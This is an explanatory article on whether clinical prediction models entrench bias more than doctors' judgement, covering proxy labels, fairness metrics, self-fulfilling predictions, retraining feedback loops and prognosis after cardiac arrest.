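# Do machine-learning systems entrench bias in medicine more than doctors' own judgement does?

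## What it means for a model or a doctor to be biased

Clinical prediction models use a patient's recorded data to estimate the risk that the patient has a disease or will suffer some later outcome. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a disease is present, from prognostic models, which estimate whether it will develop. Older models are formulas with a few inputs, while newer ones use machine learning, in which software works out from past cases how hundreds or thousands of inputs relate to the outcome. Hospitals use these models to support diagnosis, guide treatment and share out scarce care. Many researchers worry that models built on past care will repeat any unfairness in it. But doctors made the decisions in those records and would be deciding if there were no models, so the question is whether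 the models are more biased than the doctors they advise.

A woman arrives in an emergency department with chest pain and nausea. She may have a blocked coronary artery, which can kill her, or acid reflux. The doctor examines her and decides whether to order a stress test or a cardiac catheterisation, an invasive X-ray of the heart's arteries. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied this choice across 246,265 visits to one highly ranked American hospital. A model instead estimates her risk of a blockage from her medical record, perhaps at 10%. If the woman is Black or poor, the doctor may underrate her risk. The model may underrate it too, because it learned from patients whom earlier doctors had chosen to test.

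### How a record becomes a risk score

Developers start from hospital records and choose the model's inputs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used 16,405 inputs, covering age and other demographics, two years of diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs, and the symptom recorded at triage. Developers then choose a label, which is the recorded answer the model should predict. The ideal label would be whether the patient had a blockage, but hospital records don't show this for every patient. The researchers instead used whether a tested patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, reasoning that cardiologists treat the blockages they find. This is a proxy label because it stands in for what the researchers wanted to know.

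In training, the software adjusts the weight on each input until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels for one portion of the patients. The researchers then test the model on patients they held back. For a new patient, the model returns a score between 0 and 1. Someone has to set a decision threshold, the score above which the hospital acts, and choose the action. Under widely used clinical rules for suspected heart attacks, doctors should consider testing when the risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days reaches 2%. That threshold reflects a view about how many needless tests are worth one heart attack caught in time, and can't be derived from the data.

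Past bias can enter this process through doctors' choices of whom to test or treat, through what staff write down, and through the label.

Many models treat a missing test result as a normal one. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) matched Black and White emergency patients at two teaching hospitals, in Boston and Ann Arbor, by age, sex, main complaint and triage score, the urgency rating a nurse gives on arrival. In Boston, doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect infection in the bloodstream, for 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of the matched Black patients. At both hospitals, White patients were also 1.5 to 2 percentage points more likely to get blood counts and metabolic panels. Black patients were about two points more likely to be tested for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage.

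Small gaps like these can still distort a label. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients in each of two groups have an infection, and doctors test 80 of the infected patients in one group and 70 in the other. The records then show infection rates of 8% and 7%. A model that fits those records perfectly will rate the second group as healthier, and nobody can see the error in the data because the ten extra missed patients are labelled healthy. Chang and colleagues could not measure the effect on a real model because the true diagnoses of untested patients are unknown.

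Records also contain only what somebody chose to write down. The heart-attack researchers had one symptom per visit, the one that the triage nurse judged most important. The same two researchers had argued earlier, in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), that health data are unusual in having measurement error in both the inputs and the labels, so a model can reproduce existing mistakes and even magnify them. The error can also lie in the measuring scale itself. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) describe the standard grade for knee arthritis on X-rays, which dates from work on a White British population in the 1960s. The grade accounts for only a small part of the extra knee pain that Black and poorer Americans report, and a model with that grade as its label would also leave most of that extra pain unexplained.

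A model's bias can depend heavily on its label, as Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 when they analysed an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost understated their need (passage reprinted in Autor, 2025, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*). In other models the label is a doctor's decision. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained models to predict which emergency patients doctors would admit. Their records came from the Boston hospital where Chang and colleagues found that doctors admitted 37.7% of White patients and 35.0% of matched Black patients. Whatever the cause of that difference, a model that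 predicts admissions accurately is likely to reproduce it.

### When a difference is a bias

A disparity is a difference between groups of patients in care, error rates or outcomes, whatever its cause. Bias, a narrower term, is a systematic error or an unjustified difference in treatment that disadvantages one group. Researchers often use "bias" more loosely. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, for example, counts as bias any difference in a model's results or performance that may lead to unequal allocation or outcomes. But such differences have several possible sources, and *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* lists biology alongside societal, data and algorithmic bias.

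The Boston figures show how much the two ideas can differ. Before matching, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a full blood count, a gap of 9.1 points, but the White patients' median age was also nine years higher. After matching, the gap was 1.7 points. The remaining gap looks more like bias but is hardly proof of it, because the matched sample included about half of the Black patients' visits and a fifth of the White patients', and the researchers did not assess which tests the patients needed. Matching can also hide bias if nurses give one group a less urgent triage score for the same illness, but here the results barely changed when the researchers left that score out.

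When doctors treat two groups differently, it can be unclear which group is harmed. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, looked at nearly 3.7 million emergency encounters that ended in a diagnosis such as chest pain, fainting or abdominal pain. Black patients had lower odds of receiving a related diagnostic test than White patients. The researchers suggest that White patients may be getting more tests they do not need, so the gap does not necessarily mean that doctors neglected Black patients. Equal testing rates do not prove fairness either. If a disease is twice as common in one group and doctors test both groups at the same rate, they will probably miss more cases in the sicker group.

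### Four measures, two groups

Suppose a model gives every patient either a high score, meaning a 55% risk of disease, or a low score, meaning a 5% risk, and the hospital later learns who had the disease. The counts below are invented, and each group has 1,000 patients.

| | Group A (200 ill, 800 well) | Group B (100 ill, 900 well) |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 165 ill, 135 well | 55 ill, 45 well |
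| Low score | 35 ill, 665 well | 45 ill, 855 well |
| Share ill among high scores | 55% | 55% |
| Share ill among low scores | 5% | 5% |
| False-negative rate | 17.5% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 16.9% | 5% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The false-negative rate, the share of ill patients whom the model misses, measures underdiagnosis. The false-positive rate is the share of well patients who get a high score. AUC is the probability that a random patient with the disease scores above a random patient without it, with ties counting half; 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every patient with the disease scores above every patient without it. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) defines it as the condition that, among patients with a predicted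 risk of p, the outcome occurs in a share p. A model can have a good AUC and still be poorly calibrated, as *New horizons in prediction modelling using machine learning* notes. For example, halving every score in a calibrated model leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged but makes the predicted risks half what they should be.

This model is perfectly calibrated, since a given score means the same thing in both groups. But it misses 45% of the ill patients in group B and 17.5% in group A. To lower group B's miss rate to group A's without better information, the hospital would have to flag about 550 of group B's low scorers at random. Flagged patients would then have a 13% risk of being ill in group B, compared with 55% in group A.

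The conflict comes from the counting itself. Write p for the share of a group that is ill, FNR and FPR for the two error rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged patients who are ill. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a model has the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate for two groups with different disease rates, its false-positive rates for them must differ, unless it produces no false positives. Disease rates seldom match and no real model is perfect, so developers have to choose which measures to equalise, as Grote and Keeling point out. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues proved in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) that a calibrated model can equalise only one error constraint, such as the false-negative rate. Even then, it does no better than an existing model with some of its predictions randomised.

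*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a model that extracted everything the inputs reveal about the outcome would generally perform unequally across groups whose health differs. The presence or absence of a performance gap is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is fair. The paper adds that if the data misrepresent the patients, tests on those same data cannot expose the problem without some knowledge of how the distortion arose. The cost algorithm passed such a test because it was reasonably well calibrated on cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, but the Black patients were sicker.

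### What a fair comparison needs

Critics of the models argue that software trained on records of unequal care will repeat the inequality wherever hospitals install it. It may also deepen the inequality, because a prediction can change treatment and so help cause the outcome it forecast. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cancer patients who receive only palliative care because a system predicted a poor prognosis.

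The opposing argument is that models would replace unstated rules of thumb that are at least as biased as any model and harder to inspect. According to *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, emergency staff have traditionally sorted patients by intuition, often with incomplete data and under constant interruption.

Deciding between these positions requires judging doctors and models on the same patients, including those whom doctors chose not to test. In the heart-attack study, the held-back patients had 266 positive tests. Taken at face value, the model's scores implied 2,738 more among high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested, a number the researchers call implausibly large. Doctors had information that the model lacked. When the researchers added electrocardiograms for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those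 patients. Relying on the original scores would have meant blaming doctors for many mistakes they had not made.

Comparing a doctor with a model also requires a measure of the truth that depends on neither. Using the doctor's diagnosis as the label makes the doctor right by definition, and filling in missing test results with the model's predictions does the same for the model. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead used later outcomes: deaths in Social Security records, dangerous heart rhythms, and heart damage confirmed by a blood test. This data was incomplete because, apart from deaths, the researchers could see only events in patients who came back to the same health system. Treatment also alters outcomes, so *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) defines a version of calibration that compares predictions with the outcome a patient would have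 had untreated, which can't be observed in patients who were treated.

The stakes also matter. Challen and colleagues note that when dermatologists and a model classified skin lesions, the dermatologists erred towards calling harmless moles malignant. This lowered their measured accuracy, but doctors should be cautious when a missed cancer can kill, and training a model for accuracy alone does not teach it the same caution. Paulus and Kent (2020) argue in *Predictably unequal* that fairness concerns apply specifically where one answer is generally more welcome than the other, as when a score rations a scarce service. If a high score in the table brings extra nursing visits, the 45 missed patients in group B have grounds for complaint. If it leads doctors to give up on treatment, the 135 well patients in group A do. In most hospitals a clinician also decides how to act on the score, which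 is why Grote and Keeling would judge the fairness of the final decision and not of the score alone.

A comparison that meets these conditions could still support different conclusions. A model that copies the gap in its records is as biased as the doctors who produced them. It is more biased only if it widens the gap, which can happen when a hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold. For the two groups with recorded infection rates of 8% and 7%, if the model gave every patient their group's average risk and the threshold was 7.5%, the hospital would treat everyone in the first group and no one in the second. Real scores vary within each group, so the effect would be milder.

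How biased a model is and how hard its bias is to correct are separate questions. A model no more biased than doctors could still entrench a disparity if hundreds of hospitals used it and its output shaped the records used to train the next version. Its bias could also be easier to correct, since developers can change the label a model is trained to predict in one revision, while thousands of doctors change their habits slowly. Comparing how hard the two are to correct requires evidence of what happened after someone found the bias, which error rates from a single point in time don't provide.

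## How a prediction can make itself come true

A model can learn something false from accurate records if doctors' decisions produced the recorded outcomes. *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care* (Char, Shah and Magnus, 2018) gives extreme prematurity and brain injury as examples. If clinicians always withdraw care from patients with such a finding, a machine-learning system may conclude that the finding is always fatal. Shah told The Stanford Daily that doctors who then use that prognosis to decide whether a patient is worth treating will always decide against it, so nobody considers the alternative.

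The error in this example begins with doctors, and the model passes it on. A model could also start a loop of its own. In Challen and colleagues' example of cancer patients given only palliative care, a system that keeps learning would train on the results, which would strengthen its original prediction. Neither paper reported an actual case. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that researchers had seen such loops in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare.

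### How a model can be accurate and harmful

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) formally analysed a deliberately simple hospital in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. The hospital has one treatment, one outcome and one yes-or-no feature that splits the patients into two groups. Before the hospital adopts a prediction model, its doctors ignore that feature and treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, the hospital treats only patients whose predicted outcome is above a threshold, so only one group gets the treatment. The mix of patients stays the same throughout.

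In this setting a model is self-fulfilling if its AUC after the hospital starts using it is at least as high as before. That is a narrower idea than the everyday one, since it concerns only how well the model ranks patients. A model is harmful if at least one group does worse under the new rule than under the old practice. When the outcome is survival, this means that

P(survival | group, new rule) < P(survival | group, old practice).

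An invented example shows how one model can meet both definitions. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and all of them receive a burdensome treatment. Survival is 70% in group A and 50% in group B. Without treatment, it would be 60% and 20%. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts 70% and 50%. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival exceeds 60%, to spare those who seem unlikely to benefit.

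| | Survival in group A | Survival in group B | Survivors among 2,000 | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone (old practice) | 70% | 50% | 1,200 | 0.60 |
| Treat only group A (the model's rule) | 70% | 20% | 900 | 0.75 |
| Treat only group B | 60% | 50% | 1,100 | 0.55 |

The rule causes 300 more deaths, all in group B, and widens the gap in survival from 20 percentage points to 50. Yet it also makes the model look more accurate. The model correctly ranks a survivor above a patient who died whenever the survivor comes from group A and the other patient from group B, and the new rule makes such pairs more common. Group A's share of survivors rises from 58% to 78%, and group B's share of deaths rises from 63% to 73%.

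If the hospital could treat only half its patients, it should have chosen group B, where treatment adds 30 points to survival, compared with 10 in group A. That policy would have saved 200 more people than the model's rule, but the model's AUC would have been the worst of the three. The model accurately predicted how well each patient would do with treatment, but the hospital needed to know how much each patient would gain from it.

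The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good outlook, the model's AUC can't fall, however well it ranked patients beforehand. The rule harms patients whenever it takes an effective treatment away from a group. In their numerical experiments, the AUC of harmful models could rise by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between groups.

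Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to reduce overtreatment, so it reserves radiotherapy for patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would have benefited most.

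In this simple setting, only one group's treatment changes, so a hospital can work out afterwards whether the model did harm. It needs to know the old practice, the kind of rule and whether AUC rose or fell.

| Old practice | New rule | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
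| Treat everyone | Treat patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

A rising AUC is a bad sign in half of these cases. The researchers offer the table for diagnosing past mistakes and do not recommend using it to test new models.

### Why retraining can hide the damage

Calibration would have exposed the problem in the invented hospital. The model predicted that 50% of group B would survive, and 20% did.

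But a discrepancy of this kind does not always mean harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, meaning its predictions match each group's outcomes, then those outcomes have not changed. Either the hospital is treating the same patients as before, or it changed the treatment of a group for whom the treatment makes no difference. Any model that improves care will therefore lose some calibration.

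The usual remedy for poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. In the example, the new model predicts 70% for group A and 20% for group B. Both figures are correct, the AUC is 0.75, and the hospital keeps treating only group A. The recent records include no treated patients from group B, so they can't show that half of the group could have lived with treatment.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed the general theory of such cases. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model, D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on it, and ℓ for the penalty for a wrong prediction. The model's performative risk is its average penalty on the data it helped to create:

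PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) produces the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes the two because a stable model may not be optimal.

The retrained model in the example has both properties if the penalty is the squared error. When group B goes untreated and the model predicts 20% survival, the average penalty for the group is 0.16. With treatment, it would be at least 0.25, because an outcome with even odds is harder to predict than a likely death. Performative risk measures prediction errors, not deaths, so the theory's best model is the one that leaves group B untreated. A more accurate model would not help these patients. Their survival rate with treatment is 50%, so a correct prediction would still fall below the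 60% threshold, and the hospital would have to change the rule to treat them.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only above 10%. These patients go without it and die. Five years later the hospital retrains the model on its records, and the model now predicts 0%. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, the records can't show that such patients would benefit, because none of them received it.

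If a model's output goes into the patient's record, it can also influence the model's later predictions without any retraining. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) compared language models' predictions based only on a patient's current condition with their predictions when they also saw their own previous assessment. Across 4,580 points in patients' stays, seeing the earlier assessment increased the error more often than it reduced it. The study did not compare groups of patients, but it suggests that an early underestimate could affect later predictions throughout a patient's hospital stay.

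### When a useful warning looks wrong

Predictions can also prevent what they forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it forecasts, and uses two hospital models to show how this can happen in either direction. A prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, which causes the death, whereas a prediction that a patient will soon be readmitted may lead to extra follow-up that prevents the readmission.

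Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure never drops. In a later evaluation, the model seems to have exaggerated the risk. More effective treatment makes the model look less accurate, so the hospital may abandon it. To avoid this mistake, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If they usually do, poor apparent accuracy may be a sign that the warnings are helping patients.

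Retraining can create a different problem. Suppose that 40% of certain patients will go into shock without early treatment and 10% with it, and that the hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 20%. A model that predicts 40% triggers treatment, and the rate falls to 10%. The retrained model then predicts 10%, so treatment stops and the rate returns to 40%. No prediction for these patients is stable, so the hospital will alternate between giving and withholding early treatment for as long as it keeps retraining this way. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly affect outcomes, a single stable model may not exist, or may be too hard to compute.

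When Adam, Chang and colleagues published *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), nobody knew how acting on a clinical model's imperfect predictions would affect the model over time. In a later simulation using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly predicts will survive) after one round of retraining, according to I.M. Matters (2023).

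Retraining does help when patients or hospitals change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model built on emergency-department data from 2016 and 2017 through the next six years. Retraining it every six months raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Most of the deterioration without retraining came between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic. When a model's accuracy falls, a hospital has to find out whether the model's own influence is the cause, because retraining may then make the problem worse.

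### When biased decisions favour the neglected group

The choice of whom to test can also create a feedback loop, just as treatment can. Rambachan and Roth (2019) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on biased choices of this kind can be biased in the opposite direction.

Their main example is police searches, but the same logic applies to medical tests. Take two groups of 1,000 patients with chest pain. In each group, 200 patients look ill in a way that their records don't show, and 30% of these have a blocked artery. Of the 800 who look well, 5% have one. The true rate is therefore 10% in both groups. Doctors test everyone in the favoured group but only the patients who look ill in the neglected group. The model's predictions then depend on its label and on which patients the developers include.

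| What the model learns to predict | Favoured group | Neglected group |
|---|---|---|
| A blockage, among tested patients only | 10% | 30% |
| A blockage, counting untested patients as healthy | 10% | 6% |
| The doctor's decision to test | 100% | 20% |

When the model is trained only on tested patients, it rates the neglected group as three times as risky, because doctors tested only its sickest-looking members. A hospital that used these scores to order tests would favour the group that its doctors had neglected. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and proved that it gets stronger as the decision-makers become more biased. The model inherits the doctors' bias with either of the other two labels. They note that counting untested patients as healthy is common in some medical applications. This is how the ten missed infections in the earlier example disappeared from the data.

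They confirmed the pattern in data on more than 350,000 searches under New York's stop-and-frisk programme, selectively removing searches to create datasets with different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the bias grew, a model trained on whether searches found contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two labels put more of them there.

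Bias reversal happens only if decision-makers use information that the data lack and judge risk equally well in both groups, but require a higher risk in one group before they act. Doctors who misread one group's symptoms don't meet these conditions, and Rambachan and Roth say that other kinds of discrimination may lead to other conclusions. The label must also be free of bias, unlike the cost-based label discussed earlier. The neglected group gains only if a high score brings something patients want. An inflated risk of death would hurt that group if it led doctors to give up. The reversed model is also wrong, since the neglected group's real risk is 10%.

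Further retraining tends to correct that overestimate. If the hospital tests many patients in the neglected group because of the 30% score, the new results will bring the estimate down towards 10%. An underestimate isn't corrected this way. If the hospital tests only groups with a predicted risk above 8%, nobody in the neglected group will be tested, because its score is 6%. If the developers again count untested patients as healthy, the next model will put the group's risk at zero.

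In *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions*, Liu, Schechtman and colleagues (2026) describe a way to avoid this problem in discharge decisions. A hospital can observe the risk of readmission only for the length of stay a patient actually had. If it discharges people once their predicted risk falls below a fixed threshold, most patients of a given type leave at about the same point, and the hospital never learns how they would have done after a longer stay. The researchers studied a rule that instead aims for a certain number of occupied beds, so some patients leave earlier when the ward is full and stay longer when it is quiet. They proved that this variation eventually corrects a biased model, provided the model has the right mathematical form. If the same number of patients arrived every day, the bias could last indefinitely.

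A simulation based on 17,947 patients at an Indiana hospital tested the rule, starting with a model that underestimated the risk of African American patients. After 50 rounds of retraining, prediction error was about a quarter lower than under threshold rules. Better data improved the predictions for both groups, but the gap in error between African American and White patients did not shrink.

### What a machine adds to the loop

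Doctors' predictions can make themselves come true without a computer. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) describes a coma patient whose brain activity suggests a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, as predicted. For a prediction to fulfil itself, someone must believe it and act on it, the outcome must be sensitive to that action, and the predicted outcome must then occur. If the patient could have recovered, the prognosis was a fatal mistake, but the death looks the same as that of a patient who had no chance. The error doesn't come to light, so doctors have no reason to doubt the next prognosis. Studies of life support after cardiac arrest provide evidence of this problem among doctors working without a model.

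Hospitals also used fixed thresholds long before machine learning. If the rule in the invented hospital were a line in a printed protocol, group B would fare no better. Doctors have used the Manchester score, which dates from 1987, to avoid overtreating patients with small-cell lung cancer whose outlook is poor. An unwritten belief has a less definite threshold, so some doctors will treat a patient whom others would give up on. This is unfair to patients in similar condition, but it provides evidence of what treatment can do.

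Uniformity matters for the same reason. If one hospital stops treating group B and another continues, researchers can compare them and see the 30-point difference in survival. If every hospital buys the same model, they can't make that comparison. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that AI predictions can influence more outcomes as they are used more widely. But a national guideline has a similar reach, and a shared belief can too. Mertens uses the term "herd credibility" for trust in a prediction that rests on other people's trust in it. Models that hospitals train on their own patients could be less uniform than a guideline.

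The most distinctive feature of a learning system is that it can be retrained on the effects of its own predictions, though medicine has a slow version of this. As *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* explains, studies of diagnosed patients shape how doctors understand a disease, which then affects whom they diagnose. If doctors often miss a disease in women, for instance, research on diagnosed patients will describe it mainly as it appears in men, and doctors will go on missing it in women. New studies and guidelines take years, while a hospital can retrain a model every month without anyone examining why the outcomes changed.

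If developers chose not to retrain the model in the invented hospital, it would go on predicting 50% survival for group B while 20% survived. The patients would be no better off, but the discrepancy would stay visible. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, which might make a model's self-fulfilling predictions no worse than those of doctors. This weighting requires a record of who saw which prediction and what they did next. Hospitals can log a model's output automatically, but nobody records what every doctor on a ward expects.

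Models can also be slow to adapt when practice has to change suddenly. Challen and colleagues point out that staff can edit a rule-based system by hand after a drug-safety alert. A model trained on past prescriptions has no data on the alternative and may go on recommending the old drug.

### What the theorems leave out

Real doctors don't follow a model every time. If doctors in the invented hospital ignored the rule for one in five patients in group B, chosen at random, 26% of the group would survive instead of 20%. The records would then include treated patients from group B, half of whom survived. An analyst could find the benefit of treatment by comparing treated with untreated patients, but a model that ignored treatment would just predict 26%. In practice, doctors would probably make exceptions for the patients who looked strongest, so the comparison would exaggerate the benefit.

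The theorems of van Amsterdam and colleagues also cover only two groups, a single round of deployment, and hospitals that previously treated everyone or no one. With more kinds of patients, even the calibration result becomes less reassuring. For example, one score might cover two equally large sets of patients, with a treatment that raises survival by ten points in one set and lowers it by ten in the other. If the hospital withdraws the treatment from everyone with that score, average survival stays the same. The model remains perfectly calibrated, although the rule has harmed half of these patients and helped the other half. The researchers mention harm to subgroups that the model's inputs do not identify as a question for future work.

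No published case appears to show that a deployed medical model measurably widened a disparity between groups by changing treatment and then learning from the results. Liu and colleagues cite the cost-based algorithm as a prominent example of a feedback loop, but the 2019 analysis measured that algorithm's error at one point in time and didn't follow its effect on later training data. Eight years after Char and colleagues described the danger, the evidence that machines amplify bias still consists of proofs, simulations and hypothetical patients.

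The lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety, because hospitals mostly monitor a model's predictive performance, which can improve even when using the model leads to patients' deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from the American and European drug regulators on monitoring AI after approval also focuses on predictive performance. They recommend cluster-randomised trials, which give randomly chosen clinicians access to a model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials but warn that they are expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date.

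## Withdrawal of life support after cardiac arrest

Some of the best evidence that doctors' own predictions can be self-fulfilling comes from patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When the heart stops, the brain loses its oxygen supply, and many resuscitated patients don't wake up straight away. Some eventually recover fully, some wake with severe brain damage, and some never regain consciousness. Doctors keep these patients on life support while they try to tell who could still recover. If they see no real chance of recovery, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies.

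### How doctors forecast recovery

Guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before predicting a patient's outcome, because most patients who do well wake within three or four days and sedatives can make a patient seem worse than they are. Doctors then check whether the pupils react to light and the eyes blink when touched. They record the brain's electrical activity (EEG), test whether a pulse to a nerve in the arm reaches the brain's surface, and measure a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood. They may also scan the brain.

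One bad sign isn't enough to predict a poor outcome after cardiac arrest. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) found that 5 of 29 patients who later recovered well had absent eye reflexes when doctors last checked in the first week. European guidelines from 2021 call for at least two bad signs before doctors predict a poor outcome.

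Doctors make many of these decisions sooner or on less evidence. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) found that at one Pittsburgh hospital, a quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis came within 37 hours of the arrest, but half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake. According to *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, doctors in Germany limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis was unclear.

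### Why a mistaken forecast looks correct

Doctors who continue treatment find out whether their forecast was right, but if they withdraw life support, they can't tell from the patient's death whether recovery was possible. If they withdraw it from 100 patients with the same test results, the records will show 100 deaths even if 20 of those patients could have recovered.

In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) call a self-fulfilling prediction transformative if it changed the patient's outcome, and operative if the outcome would have been poor anyway. Nobody can tell the two apart, so even correct predictions provide no evidence of how good a test is. The direct way to find out would be to keep treating patients with a poor prognosis, but this could leave some alive in a condition they and their families wanted to avoid.

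### What the experts thought

Elmer and colleagues instead asked specialists what would have happened. Their study covered 2,391 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 became brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died with their prospects unknown. The paper's summary describes all 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal of life support, but the detailed results list 867 withdrawals and 564 deaths from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included those 564 because doctors may have held back treatments such as dialysis.

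The panel had 38 experts from several countries. Groups of three or four met by video call to review each case, including the brain scans and EEGs. Each expert then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued, choosing from seven ranges between "no chance" and "more likely than not". For 913 patients (63.8%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more.

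| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert | Every expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The figure of 913 depends on a low threshold, because the researchers counted a patient if even one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. The median estimate was below 1%, and for nearly half of the patients the experts disagreed about whether the chance reached 1%. The researchers chose 1% because clinicians in an earlier survey considered it relevant to decisions. They also counted patients as recovered if they would have been conscious but dependent on others, which many cardiac-arrest studies do not.

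When the experts unknowingly rated 34 cases again a year or more later, their estimates typically stayed in the same range. They also gave high estimates to 30 patients who had recovered, but this was easier because they saw those patients' records right up to discharge. Neither check shows whether patients given a 5% chance of recovery would have recovered 5% of the time. The experts may share the pessimism they were asked to assess, because they knew the patients had died and had trained in a field where withdrawing life support hides mistaken predictions. They could also have been too hopeful. Experts from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders, and there is no way to tell which were more accurate.

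### Ten models of the same patients

Anyone who trains a model to predict recovery has to decide how to handle missing outcomes. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) compared ten models that used the same learning method and differed only in how they handled them. Of the 2,676 patients, 1,026 had known outcomes, and the same expert panel's estimates were available for most of the others. Four models relied on hospital records alone, and six used the experts' estimates in some form. Five of the ten show the range.

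| Treatment of patients with unknown outcomes | AUC on known outcomes | Share of unknown patients at or below a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Leave them out of training | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use every expert's estimate | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use only the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

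The models were almost equally accurate for patients with known outcomes, but they often disagreed about the rest. For 323 patients, about a fifth of those with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. Doctors often use 1% as the threshold for discussing withdrawal, so the choice of model could decide whether a patient lives. The models also ranked patients differently. For one patient, the model trained on the most optimistic expert predicted a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied similar patients predicted under 5%. For another patient, the same two models disagreed in the opposite direction.

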